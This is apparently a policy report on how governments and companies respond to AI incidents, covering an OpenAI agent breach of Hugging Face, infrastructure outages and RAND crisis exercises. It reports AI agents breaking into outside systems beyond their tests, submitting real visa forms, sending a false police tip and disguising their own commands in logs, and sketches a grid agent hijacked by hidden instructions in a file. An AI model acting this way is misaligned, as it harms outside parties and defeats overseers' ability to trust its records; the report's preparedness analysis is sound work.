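An address in Hugging Face's evidence pointed to OpenAI, although it is unclear when anyone at Hugging Face first noticed it or knew what it was. A public duty desk could have called the handful of leading developers on 16 July, asked each to check its cyber tests, and compared their addresses with those in Hugging Face's logs. The desk would have needed little more than a contact list and the trust of both sides. The call would have come too late for Hugging Face, where the attack had ended, but OpenAI might have been able to stop the agents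 before they got so far into its own systems. This seems the most useful and the cheapest thing a standing body could have done in July.

Even after the connection was clear, OpenAI needed time to shut everything down. It reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with the family of research models behind most of the attack, then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. If a developer can take nine days to find the last running version of a model on its own machines, responders searching other people's data centres should expect to take much longer.

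### Whether any government agency took part

Hugging Face said in its 16 July disclosure that it had reported the breach to law enforcement. According to CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*, which relays a Reuters investigation, the company had contacted the FBI before it heard from OpenAI about the agents. Reuters could not establish whether the FBI had opened a formal investigation, and the FBI declined to comment. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but wouldn't specify them.

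There is no public sign that any agency helped contain the attack or repair the damage, though one may have done so confidentially. In its account of the response, OpenAI names outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research and the affected companies, but no public body. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) mentions a later subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and requests from other states. These may establish who was at fault, but they did not help Hugging Face in July.

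A police report was also poorly suited to the incident, because police look for a culprit, while in July Hugging Face mainly needed to know where the attack came from and whether it was still going on. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint after OpenAI came forward.

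The outside investigation was also private, and OpenAI set the terms. METR's team spent six days on the premises. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and had the right to remove any non-public information other than the basic terms of the engagement. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It writes that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced some judgement calls in the drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

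The team also had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read most of the approximately 1,300 very long transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, the test agents had disguised some of the commands they ran. The alterations it saw were all small, but they mean that future investigators can't assume an agent's own record is accurate.

METR's work was still useful because it supplied the number of agents and corrected the first account of their motive. But it covered only the agents' behaviour, not OpenAI's handling of the incident. A public investigator with the power to demand evidence could have asked who decided to restart the tests on 7 July and what that person knew.

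### Cases that took months

Hugging Face learned the source of its attack nine days after the intrusion began, which was relatively quick. Anthropic disclosed some incidents in July and more in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two of them.

In one incident, a model being tested was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it to submit 20 incomplete applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the incident to the government. The case fits the official definition of a control incident well.

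In the other case, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained about the delay. The incident was much smaller than the Hugging Face breach, but a false tip can waste officers' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and by October there was little chance of preventing either.

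The longest precisely dated delay was in Australia. A portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, was accessed on 18 June. The access was discovered in August, and the government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after it happened. A parliamentary hearing took up the case in October.

The table gives the delays. In every case except the first, the affected organisation was itself a public body.

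| Case | Start | Discovery | Affected organisation or government told | Delay from start to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | 11 July | By Hugging Face by 16 July; by OpenAI on 19–20 July | 20 July, by OpenAI | 9 days |
| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | 84 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | July | Late September | Early October | 2 to 3 months |
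| US visa applications | May, and again in August | By October | By October | Up to about 5 months from the first application |

Hugging Face could notice the attack on it because hacking leaves traces that security tools scan for. An incomplete visa form or a false tip looks like many others that an office receives, so the recipient is unlikely to notice that an AI agent sent it. Someone would have to read the developer's logs to find out. Even AISI, which was watching for dangerous behaviour, took about three days to notice what its own agents were doing on the live internet.

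This limits what the reporting rules adopted since then can achieve. Reporting deadlines normally start when a developer discovers an incident. In the Philadelphia case, most of the delay came before discovery, and the police heard within a week or two after it. A 72-hour deadline would have made more difference in the Medicare case, where between 10 and 40 days passed after discovery. To discover incidents sooner, developers would have to monitor their tests as they run, as OpenAI now says it does for its most capable models.

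Companies also have a reason to delay reporting incidents. Hoefer points out that a candid report of what failed and what the engineers knew at the time is as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Stan reported that the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force responded to the Anthropic case by warning that they would not tolerate delayed notification. That warning may lead companies to report known incidents sooner, but it could also make some companies less eager to search old logs for incidents nobody has noticed.

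### The absence of a public team

In the US cases, companies handled nearly all of the response. Hugging Face found the attack on its systems, OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and Anthropic reported both of its cases. The FBI received a report, and in October the Force told Anthropic to help the organisations its agents had affected. No standing public team appears to have taken charge of any of these cases. Australia's parliamentary hearing came a month after the government learned of the Medicare case, so it too was oversight rather than an emergency response.

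Four cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and they are only some of the roughly 30 that Mitiga's executive counted. Typical delays may be longer than these, because incidents that nobody has noticed yet can't be included. On the other hand, developers searched their records with unusual care after July, and some of the old incidents they found may have been too minor for anyone to look for earlier.

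None of the four incidents was a national emergency either. They did not close a hospital or stop a payment system, and a government can reasonably leave a contained break-in at a technology company to that company. Hugging Face had engineers who worked around the clock, money for forensic specialists and its own computers to analyse the attack. The incidents are therefore much stronger evidence of slow notice than of a shortage of public responders. That shortage would show up if the victims could neither repair their own systems nor close while they waited for help.

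## Infrastructure emergencies to plan for, judged from past outages

Hospitals, power companies and payment firms can't close for a week while they wait for help, so a shortage of responders would probably be noticed there first. Their past outages give planners a fair idea of how long such emergencies last and who does the repairs, even though AI played no part in most of them. Planners can base a scenario on a past outage in each of five areas: electricity, shared software, health payments, fuel and financial markets.

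### Electricity

Mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, calls it the most severe blackout in Europe for over 20 years. The inquiry found many interacting causes. Voltage had been unsteady since mid-morning, some conventional power stations did too little to control it, and many wind and solar plants ran on fixed settings that did not respond to voltage changes.

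When the voltage rose too high, generators disconnected to prevent damage, which raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect. According to a briefing on ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the first major loss of generation occurred in Granada at 12:32:57. The power lines to France and Morocco disconnected 24 seconds later.

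The grid's automatic systems cut off customers to balance supply and demand, but this couldn't stop a collapse driven by high voltage. Earlier that day, operators had calmed oscillations (rhythmic swings in the grid) with measures that also raised the voltage. Staff switched the shunt reactors, large coils that lower voltage, by hand. About 42% of the reactors' capacity was unconnected just before the collapse, and staff had no time to connect it.

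Recovery began quickly because France still had power. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, re-energised its first substation at 12:43 through the French connection (Red Eléctrica, 2025). Operators also brought up hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power, built small "islands" of working grid around them and joined the islands together. Some early attempts failed, according to Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission network was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00, and by 07:00 Spain had restored 99.95% of demand.

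The Spanish ministry responsible for energy declared an electricity crisis under an existing plan, and the National Security Council met six times in about two days. The minister said at a press conference that operators had followed protocols they had practised in simulations (La Moncloa, *Consejo de Ministros*, transcript, 2025). She had an interest in praising the response, but the restoration times support her.

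At that press conference, a day after power returned, she said officials would still visit the operators to check for a cyberattack. Spain had restored its grid without knowing why it failed, and the final report took almost eleven months. Restoring power before finding the cause is fine after an accident, but it would be risky if an AI agent still had access to the controls.

Card purchases that day were about 55%, or €400 million, lower than on a similar Monday. Tuesday's were €100 million above normal, so some of the spending was only delayed. Crónica Económica reported that the government's first upper estimate of the total loss was €800 million, while the employers' federation put it at €1.6 billion.

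### Shared software and cloud services

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but this did not fix machines that had already crashed. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) cites Microsoft's estimate that 8.5 million devices were affected, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Some worked again after several restarts, while others needed further steps. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) reports that about 99% of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

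Digital Health Insights reports that a study in JAMA Network Open found detectable disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals with available data. It also gives rough loss estimates of $5–10 billion for Fortune 500 companies and nearly $2 billion for health care. No official inquiry appears to have produced a total.

Recovery times varied widely between victims. According to Cho and colleagues, most airlines were back to normal after the weekend, but Delta cancelled more than 5,500 flights, and its problems continued into the next week. The Congressional Research Service's *CrowdStrike IT Outage* (2024) reports that emergency call centres in Phoenix and Portland lost their computerised dispatch systems and took details by hand. In Middletown, Ohio, emergency calls didn't arrive at all, and the police had to publish other numbers. Some staff at the Department of Homeland Security, the parent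 department of CISA, also had trouble logging in, according to the same report. A standing body that runs the same software as everyone else could lose its own computers during an emergency it is meant to handle.

CISA published updates and directed victims to CrowdStrike's repair instructions. In *Widespread IT Outage Due to CrowdStrike Update* (2024), it also passed on reports that criminals were exploiting the confusion. The Federal Communications Commission assessed the damage to emergency calls, but it has little authority over the software suppliers that emergency call centres depend on. CrowdStrike, Microsoft and the customers' technicians did most of the repairs.

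According to Amazon, the Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 began when two automatic processes that maintained internet addresses for a database service got out of step, and one deleted records that the other had just put in place. The automation couldn't repair the damage, so engineers did it by hand. The database was back in under three hours, but problems in other services that relied on it made the outage last about 15 hours in total. Customers could do little except wait. The outage caused problems for banks and the tax authority in Britain, and the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee asked ministers why they had not yet put Amazon under the rules for critical suppliers to the financial sector.

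### Health payments

Change Healthcare, part of UnitedHealth Group, passes claims and payments between US insurers, hospitals and pharmacies. In February 2024 criminals entered through a remote-access portal that lacked multi-factor authentication, and nine days later they encrypted Change's systems. UnitedHealth's chief executive told the Senate that the company cut its connections to Change to stop the attack from spreading and paid a $22 million ransom.

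Hospitals stayed open, but many couldn't bill for their work. In an American Hospital Association survey of almost 1,000 hospitals, 94% reported financial harm and 74% reported effects on patient care, such as delays in getting treatments authorised. Most pharmacy claims were being processed again in about two weeks, but some other services took months to restore. UnitedHealth put its own cost for 2024 at about $3.1 billion. The federal health department relaxed billing rules, arranged advances for hospitals and investigated the data breach, while UnitedHealth rebuilt the system.

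This emergency unfolds more slowly than a blackout and is perhaps easier to underestimate, because a clinic can treat patients for several weeks before it runs out of cash.

### Fuel

Colonial Pipeline carries around 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 7 May 2021 an employee found a ransom note on its office network. The attackers had used an old remote-access account with no second login check. The company didn't know whether the attackers could reach the systems that run the pumps, so it shut the whole pipeline, which took about 15 minutes. It restarted five days later.

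In the 2021 Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack, the company itself, not the attackers, stopped the flow of fuel as a precaution. Panic buying then made the shortage worse, and thousands of filling stations ran dry. The company paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the Justice Department later recovered roughly half. The federal government mainly helped move fuel by other routes. Transport officials let tanker drivers work longer hours, and the Environmental Protection Agency suspended some fuel standards. Within weeks, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to report cyber incidents to CISA.

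Closing the pipeline was defensible given what the company knew at dawn. Specialists who could confirm within a day that the pumps were clean might have made the shortage much briefer.

### Financial markets

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The joint inquiry by the two US market regulators traced it to an unsettled market and one large automated order to sell futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold in proportion to recent trading volume, regardless of price. Fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

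An automatic rule at the futures exchange then paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and prices began to recover. Some shares still traded at absurd prices, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. There is no agreed figure for the losses. Within weeks, regulators added trading pauses for single shares. In March 2020, the older market-wide halts stopped US share trading for 15 minutes on each of four days.

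Pausing trading for five seconds worked because nobody needs to buy a share at that exact moment, but people may need a ventilator or a water pump at any moment.

### What AI could change

The effects of AI on such emergencies have to be inferred. The table lists a possible AI version of each outage and the resource that would probably run out first.

| Scenario | The real outage | AI version to plan for (inference) | Likely shortage |
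|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Collapse within seconds; 16 hours to restore Spain's network | One agent makes the same voltage error at several grid companies | Trained control-room staff |
| Shared software | 78-minute fault; ten days to reach about 99% recovery | An agent plants a harmful change in an update that hospitals and banks install | Technicians who can visit machines |
| Health payments | Two weeks to several months | Attackers use agents to disable several claims processors in one week | Cash and spare processing capacity |
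| Fuel | 15 minutes to shut down; five days to restart | An agent gets into the office network and nobody knows whether it reached the pumps | People who can check control systems |
| Financial markets | About half an hour | Trading agents built on one model all react to the same false report | Pauses that work across markets |

The number of simultaneous victims may matter most, because most of the recoveries above relied on help from somebody nearby who was unaffected. Spain could draw power from France, and the airlines had specialists who weren't also needed at every port. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, an attacker could use a swarm of agents against targets around the world at once. If both sides of a border lost power, operators would have to rely on their own black-start plants, and the blackout would probably last longer.

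The speed AI adds seems less important during the failure itself, since the Iberian grid collapsed too fast for human intervention without any help from AI. It matters more beforehand, when an attacker is learning how a network works. For example, between December 2025 and February 2026 an unknown attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models to break into several government organisations in Mexico. One victim was a water and drainage utility serving the Monterrey area. *AI in the Breach*, by the industrial security company Dragos, says Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program and, within hours of getting into the office network, identified a server linked to the industrial systems.

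Nobody had told Claude to look for industrial equipment. It tried many passwords on the server and failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the water controls. Dragos also says that current models offer attackers no new industrial techniques and that it has not seen AI cause the kind of disruption people fear. That judgement has some credibility because the company sells protection and would gain from a more alarming one. But it dates from May 2026, and the attack predates Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra, which did much better in AISI's tests.

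The warning also spread slowly. WaterISAC, which shares security information among US water utilities, relayed the findings on 7 May in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), more than three months after the break-in began.

An accident could spread through a shared model without an attacker. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents" to AI. Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and leave little slack for correcting errors. Jackson expects AI agents to make such systems less predictable, and cites a 2026 Deloitte survey in which only one in five companies using AI had mature rules for governing autonomous agents. Companies that rely on the same model for control could all make the same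 mistake at the same time, which would rarely happen if each used a different control program. A backup product might not help if it was built on the same model.

An AI agent might undo a repair, as the one at the sign-in supplier did, so responders would have to keep watching equipment they had already fixed. The faults behind the CrowdStrike and Iberian outages did not adapt to repairs in this way. Responders might also have fewer tools. CSIS describes attacks in which a cleverly worded prompt turns an AI defence against its owner. And if officials shut down a widely used model, every security team that uses it to read logs would lose it at the same time.

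### When containment causes the outage

Colonial and Change Healthcare both caused much of the visible damage to their customers by deliberately disconnecting systems. The Iberian generators disconnected automatically to prevent damage to the equipment, and together these disconnections brought down the grid. In all three cases disconnecting was reasonable for the equipment's owners, so a national body should know beforehand what else would stop if they disconnected.

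Switching off a shared AI service poses the same problem on a larger scale. If an agent is misusing a model that thousands of organisations rent, leaving the model on lets the agent continue, but turning it off might stop a hospital from sorting its scans or a bank from checking payments for fraud. The developer may know who its customers are but not which of them could cope without it for a day. The customers might not know either, because the model could be inside a product they bought from someone else.

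The developer usually has options short of a full shutdown. It can cancel the agent's credentials, return everyone to last week's version, limit the model to giving advice, or close the service to one industry at a time. These take longer to arrange than a full shutdown, and each requires the developer to know where the problem is. If an agent were spreading through the service, a full shutdown could be the less harmful choice. The official deciding would need to know how many hours the hospitals can manage without the service, and the hospitals have to provide that number before the emergency.

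Fallback operation means continuing the essential part of a service without the failed system. The Phoenix call centre could do this because callers still got through and staff could write down an address. A hospital that has used AI to sort scans for five years may have too few radiologists to read them all, so its fallback would need a rule about which patients wait. The hospital would also need recent records on a machine that doesn't depend on the model, and another way for staff to sign in.

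A good plan can fail because of a small dependency. During Spain's blackout, according to La Moncloa, payment systems worked normally, but some shops' card terminals had no electricity or had run out of battery. The most reliable way to find such dependencies is probably to switch the AI service off on a quiet afternoon, with the old procedure ready, and see who calls to report a problem.

### A faulty agent at twelve grid companies

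In a second hypothetical emergency, twelve grid companies in one country let an AI agent switch their shunt reactors. Companies would be tempted to buy such an agent after the Iberian inquiry, since manual switching was too slow in 2025. The agent runs on a model that hospitals and banks also use.

At 16:00 the AI company installs an update. Twenty minutes later, voltage is rising slowly at three of the grid companies because the agent predicts that it will fall and is disconnecting reactors. Staff in each control room see a small local fault. The same fault at three companies with different equipment suggests a common cause, but someone has to be able to compare them. Grid operators already exchange a lot of data, so the reserve adds only a little at this stage. It needs a duty desk that the control rooms know to call, and an AI specialist who asks what the three companies have in common.

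At 16:45 generators in one region disconnect, and two million people lose power.

By 17:00, one hour after the update, the companies have to decide what to do with the agent, without knowing whether it is faulty or hijacked. If all twelve remove it, their staff will have to manage hundreds of reactors by hand as evening demand rises. A safer first step is for each company to set its own control system to reject any command from the agent to disconnect more reactors, so that the block holds even if the agent is hostile. Staff can then reconnect reactors by hand, starting where the voltage is highest.

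The companies can do all this on their own authority. They also need the AI company to freeze its updates and save its logs, and most AI companies would presumably agree immediately. The reserve supplies a procedure everyone accepted beforehand, a specialist available by phone, and a duty officer who can order the freeze if the AI company hesitates.

At 22:00, six hours in, neighbouring regions are feeding power back into the blacked-out region. It now appears from the logs that the agent read a maintenance file containing hidden instructions. This looks like a hijacking, although the update may have made the agent more vulnerable to one. An adviser proposes shutting the model down for every customer.

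It would be better to close only the grid service for now. The hospitals and banks don't use the maintenance file, and closing the hospitals' service at night would affect wards with few staff. The AI company should watch the hospitals' and banks' accounts closely, and the hospitals should have their fallback procedures ready by morning. If the logs showed the attacker's instructions reaching a hospital, this recommendation would change. Patients are at risk either way, so the senior official named in the plan should consult a health adviser as well as the engineers.

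By this point the reserve also sends fuel for hospital generators in the dark region and engineers to search the grid companies' computers for access that the attacker left behind. It supplies an unrelated AI model, running on the reserve's own computers, to analyze the evidence, since the suspect model should not be trusted to do so. Before power returns to the last districts, the engineers have to confirm that the agent can no longer switch anything there. This check could add hours to the blackout, and ministers will be under pressure to skip it.

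After three days everyone has power, but the twelve companies are still switching reactors by hand and their staff are tired. Some managers want the agent back. The AI company should first replay the incident on an isolated copy to see whether the repair works. One grid company could then restore the agent, with a firm limit on how many reactors it may switch in an hour, and the others could wait a week before doing the same.

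Until then the companies need relief staff, which are the hardest thing for a reserve to supply. An experienced operator from elsewhere can't safely take over an unfamiliar control room on the third day of a crisis. The reserve would need people who already trained in that room, probably recent retirees, and would have to pay to keep their qualifications current. Investigators are easier to borrow. The European panel on the Iberian blackout had leaders from the Austrian and Hungarian grid companies, which the failure hadn't affected.

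## Crisis exercises and expert panels

Grid companies and officials can practise decisions, such as when to let the agent back, before a blackout happens. They usually do this in a tabletop exercise, where a facilitator describes an emergency to the people who would have to handle it and asks what they would do. The facilitator then makes things worse. For example, one consultant who runs exercises for energy companies pretends that the chief information officer is trapped in a lift (Hurley, *How to get your tabletop exercise started*). Nobody touches a real system, so an exercise can be cheap and short. In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute exercises about AI failures. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) recommends holding these exercises before a failure occurs.

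An exercise can reveal that two officials both think they are in charge, that a decision depends on information nobody has, or that an option everyone was counting on doesn't exist. Planners can't use it to estimate how likely the emergency is, because the organisers decide in advance that it happens. Girven, one of the organisers of the best-known AI exercises, says their goal is preparedness rather than prediction.

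### RAND's rogue agents

Those exercises are RAND's "Day After AGI" series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes one scenario, Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times over two months starting in spring 2025, with different players each time.

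Each run took two hours and required no preparation. The players played the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US President on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Adviser. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks have hit other countries, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, the government learns that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. They are spreading through networks worldwide and taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

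RAND set the attack in late 2025 or early 2026, and nothing like it has happened.

Of the 50 players in the four groups, 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations and 17 were current or former officials, seven of them at the most senior level. One group consisted entirely of current and former officials, while another had one official among twelve players. RAND invited people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies. That list doesn't include the Department of Homeland Security, which CISA is part of, or any company that runs infrastructure.

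In every run, the players tried to work out who was behind the attack, because each possible culprit called for a different response and the responses were incompatible. If it was China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter a Chinese move in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks.

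The scenario may explain some of this, since it gave players military options against suspected states in the first turn. But Hugging Face had similar trouble identifying its attacker in July 2026, and fortunately nobody had to make a military decision in the meantime.

The players did find some "no-regret" responses, steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. (The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting where two members of Congress and a group of experts looked for similar government actions.) This supports giving a duty officer authority to take reversible steps before anyone knows the cause. It also suggests a limit to the harm-based trigger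 proposed earlier, which could release engineers and money but couldn't help a president decide whom to confront.

### The options that players lacked

The players struggled most with how to switch off dangerous machines without switching off everything. In all four runs, they doubted that the government could order a large shutdown of connected machines. They didn't know which machines were in use or most at risk, and many might come from foreign manufacturers. They also wanted a list of vulnerable infrastructure to disconnect, but had only the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. A player from CISA or a grid company might have offered something better, so this gap could be partly due to who took part.

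They also asked what their emergency measures would do to the economy and to ordinary people, and nobody could give them an estimate.

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the rogue agents but was unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Players in one run pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the phone and data networks the government would need to coordinate a response. All four groups wanted backup systems for essential services and a private channel to Beijing, set up in advance.

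Two of the groups discussed what to tell the public. At first they mainly wanted to avoid panic. Once the players knew that the attackers were AI agents, some argued that civilians should help, perhaps by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others replied that people might wreck equipment needed for the recovery. Neither group settled the question, but both agreed that the government would need a prepared message either way.

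Smith and colleagues conclude that three things are needed before such a crisis: a way to analyse AI models and cyberattacks quickly, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan. The players doubted the government could do the analysis alone, since most people with the skills work for AI companies, and some suggested a standing partnership with those companies. Many also thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn.

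The report lists seven main capabilities and five playbooks that players wanted. These requests are sensible, but nobody had to choose between them on a fixed budget. RAND's planned further runs would partly address this by giving some players the missing tools, such as rapid attribution, to see whether they cope better. Results from those runs would be more useful for designing a reserve than another list of requests.

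### Exercises with governments and companies

CISA held its two AI exercises in 2024. The first lasted four hours and brought more than 50 specialists from agencies and companies to a Microsoft building in Virginia, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. CISA wanted to see how companies would respond to an AI incident with several stages, and what they and the government would need to tell each other. The exercise covered incidents that endanger an AI system or the systems and data connected with it. The AI was therefore the target, unlike in the summer of 2026, when AI agents were the intruders.

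CISA published its AI playbook in January 2025, after companies tried out a draft in the second exercise. It is a voluntary guide to what companies should share about AI incidents and weaknesses, and what CISA does with the information. CISA doesn't appear to have revised it since. The playbook may still help a company whose AI system has been hacked, but it provides no responders and no authority over suppliers. The ten practices of October 2026 are more relevant to a developer whose own agent has broken out.

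The most useful recent exercises with serving officials took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports on one session in each country. RAND's European branch developed the sessions with AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute. The officials played cabinet ministers facing large-scale cyberattacks by criminals who were using FlowGPT, a fictional model that the government had funded and promoted. In the second turn, a rival company released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer solved the problem.

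The funding added a difficulty that RAND's American scenario lacked. Ministers who acted against the developer would have had to admit a failure of their own and damage a company they considered a national asset. They also relied on the developer's account of how dangerous the model was because they had no independent way to measure it. A standing body that reports to the department promoting the AI industry could face the same conflict.

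Shamir and colleagues report that the officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they should have been responding to one. This is a good argument for agreeing beforehand on the threshold for a national crisis. Shamir and colleagues also found that specific, practical information for the most exposed organisations was more useful than a broad public warning or silence. In the invented emergency at the sign-in supplier, that would mean telling hospitals which keys to replace before announcing that an AI agent had attacked them.

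Governments may hold other AI exercises in private, so the public record is a poor guide to their number. A government with a written plan may not have rehearsed it. According to The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), China has the only national-level plan for an AI crisis. Australia intends to handle AI incidents under its existing crisis framework, and the article warns that officials might then default to cyber arrangements that don't fit. An afternoon's exercise would be an inexpensive way to test whether they would.

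AI companies are rehearsing too, as Curi (2026) revealed in October in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* relays that the scenarios include a rogue AI disrupting finance, telecommunications, power or water, and that one topic is how to educate Congress afterwards. OpenAI said that its teams work through a range of scenarios and don't treat them as inevitable. Companies can reasonably prepare for the politics, but a hospital would benefit more from an exercise about who should contact whom. The companies would presumably learn more too if some of those likely to be harmed took part.

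In another RAND scenario, from *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), an AI-designed virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. In a third report, *Infinite Potential* on "societal warfare", China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. The table compares the exercises.

| Exercise | Players | Emergency | What was missing or most wanted |
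|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, rogue agents (2025) | 50 in four runs | Cyberattack by uncontrolled AI agents | Attribution, targeted shutdown, a response plan |
| RAND, virus (published 2026) | 119 in ten runs | Pandemic from an AI-designed virus | Biological surveillance and early warning |
| RAND, societal warfare (2025–26) | Seven runs, including former federal officials | Foreign influence campaign, then physical attacks | Timely attribution, contact between federal and state officials |
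| Germany, Netherlands, France (published 2026) | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three sessions | Criminal misuse of a state-backed model | A crisis threshold, independent testing of the model |
| CISA, first exercise (2024) | More than 50 | Cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system | Ways to share information (the exercise's aim) |

Players in several of these exercises asked for quick technical analysis and a plan written beforehand. At a separate simulation in Washington in April 2025, about a suspected loss of control at an AI company, one participant complained that there was no plan or manual, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than the number of exercises suggests, because RAND designed four of the five in the table using the same method. Players who have just spent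 two hours in a crisis without a plan will also naturally want one.

The organisers also have their own views. The RAND centre that organised the rogue-agent exercises has donors including Open Philanthropy, Longview and the investor Jaan Tallinn, who have all long funded work on catastrophic AI risk. RAND says that donors have no influence over its findings. However, the invited players were mostly people who already worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, and hospital managers might have asked for very different things.

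### Whether practice improves the real response

RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI says it has run hundreds of these simulations. None of the reports above tests whether participants later handled an emergency better than people who hadn't taken part.

Evidence from other fields on whether exercises work is mixed. Some of the best comes from medicine, because researchers there can compare trained and untrained staff on the same task. Doctors and nurses who practise a skill on mannequins or in mock emergencies generally perform it better afterwards. But they repeat a defined procedure many times with feedback, whereas a minister might discuss a rogue AI agent once, for two hours, and never learn whether the decision was right.

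Large disaster exercises have found serious problems that governments then did not fully fix. In July 2004, officials in Louisiana rehearsed a fictional hurricane, Pam, that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city thirteen months later, and a congressional inquiry found that the authorities had only partly put the lessons of Pam into practice. In 2016 the British government ran Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country wasn't ready for a severe influenza pandemic, and many of the weaknesses it identified remained when Covid-19 arrived. A reserve should therefore give someone the money and the duty to fix the problems an exercise finds, and set a date to check that they have been fixed.

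Spain's restoration of its grid in 2025 is a more hopeful case, if the minister was right that operators followed protocols they had practised in simulations. They had rehearsed their own jobs on a system they knew well. That kind of practice is probably closer to what responders need than a discussion among people playing cabinet members, although ministers need practice too.

Brian Donohue, a security researcher quoted by Hurley, complains that many companies hold tabletop exercises only because they have heard it's a good idea, and end up with no measurable outcome. Some practitioners set measures of success beforehand, such as response time and whether the problem reached the right person. A national body could do this without an elaborate scenario. At 02:00 on an ordinary Sunday, it could call the supplier, the developer and the official who would decide on a shutdown, record how long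 it takes to get all three on the line, and repeat the test six months later. A drop from five hours to forty minutes would be modest evidence of improvement.

The same drill could check whether a developer has what Brennen calls a short-term containment plan, for handling an AI system during the weeks it may take to understand a failure. Brennen also wants policies to give guidance on "surveillance vs. interdiction", or when to watch a misbehaving system and when to stop it. OpenAI's staff faced this choice on 27 June, when they let the ExploitGym run continue. An exercise could test whether a new rule would change a tired engineer's decision.

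### What expert panels expect to work

An expert panel can assess questions that an exercise can't test, such as which policies have a chance of adoption. In the Delphi method, a structured way of collecting such opinions, experts answer a questionnaire separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and can then revise their own. This stops one confident person from dominating, as can happen in a meeting, but experts may also move towards the average only because it is the average.

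Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, consulted 24 US experts in three rounds in January and February 2025. The experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures that might push AI developers to make a catastrophe less likely. They considered voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks the most promising. They considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. They were unsure whether most of the categories were desirable or feasible, and their doubts about feasibility grew over the rounds. They thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

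That forecast has been fairly accurate so far, since the White House accord is voluntary and the shutdown bills have not passed. But the panel answered more than a year before the Hugging Face breach, and some members might now be less pessimistic about mandatory rules.

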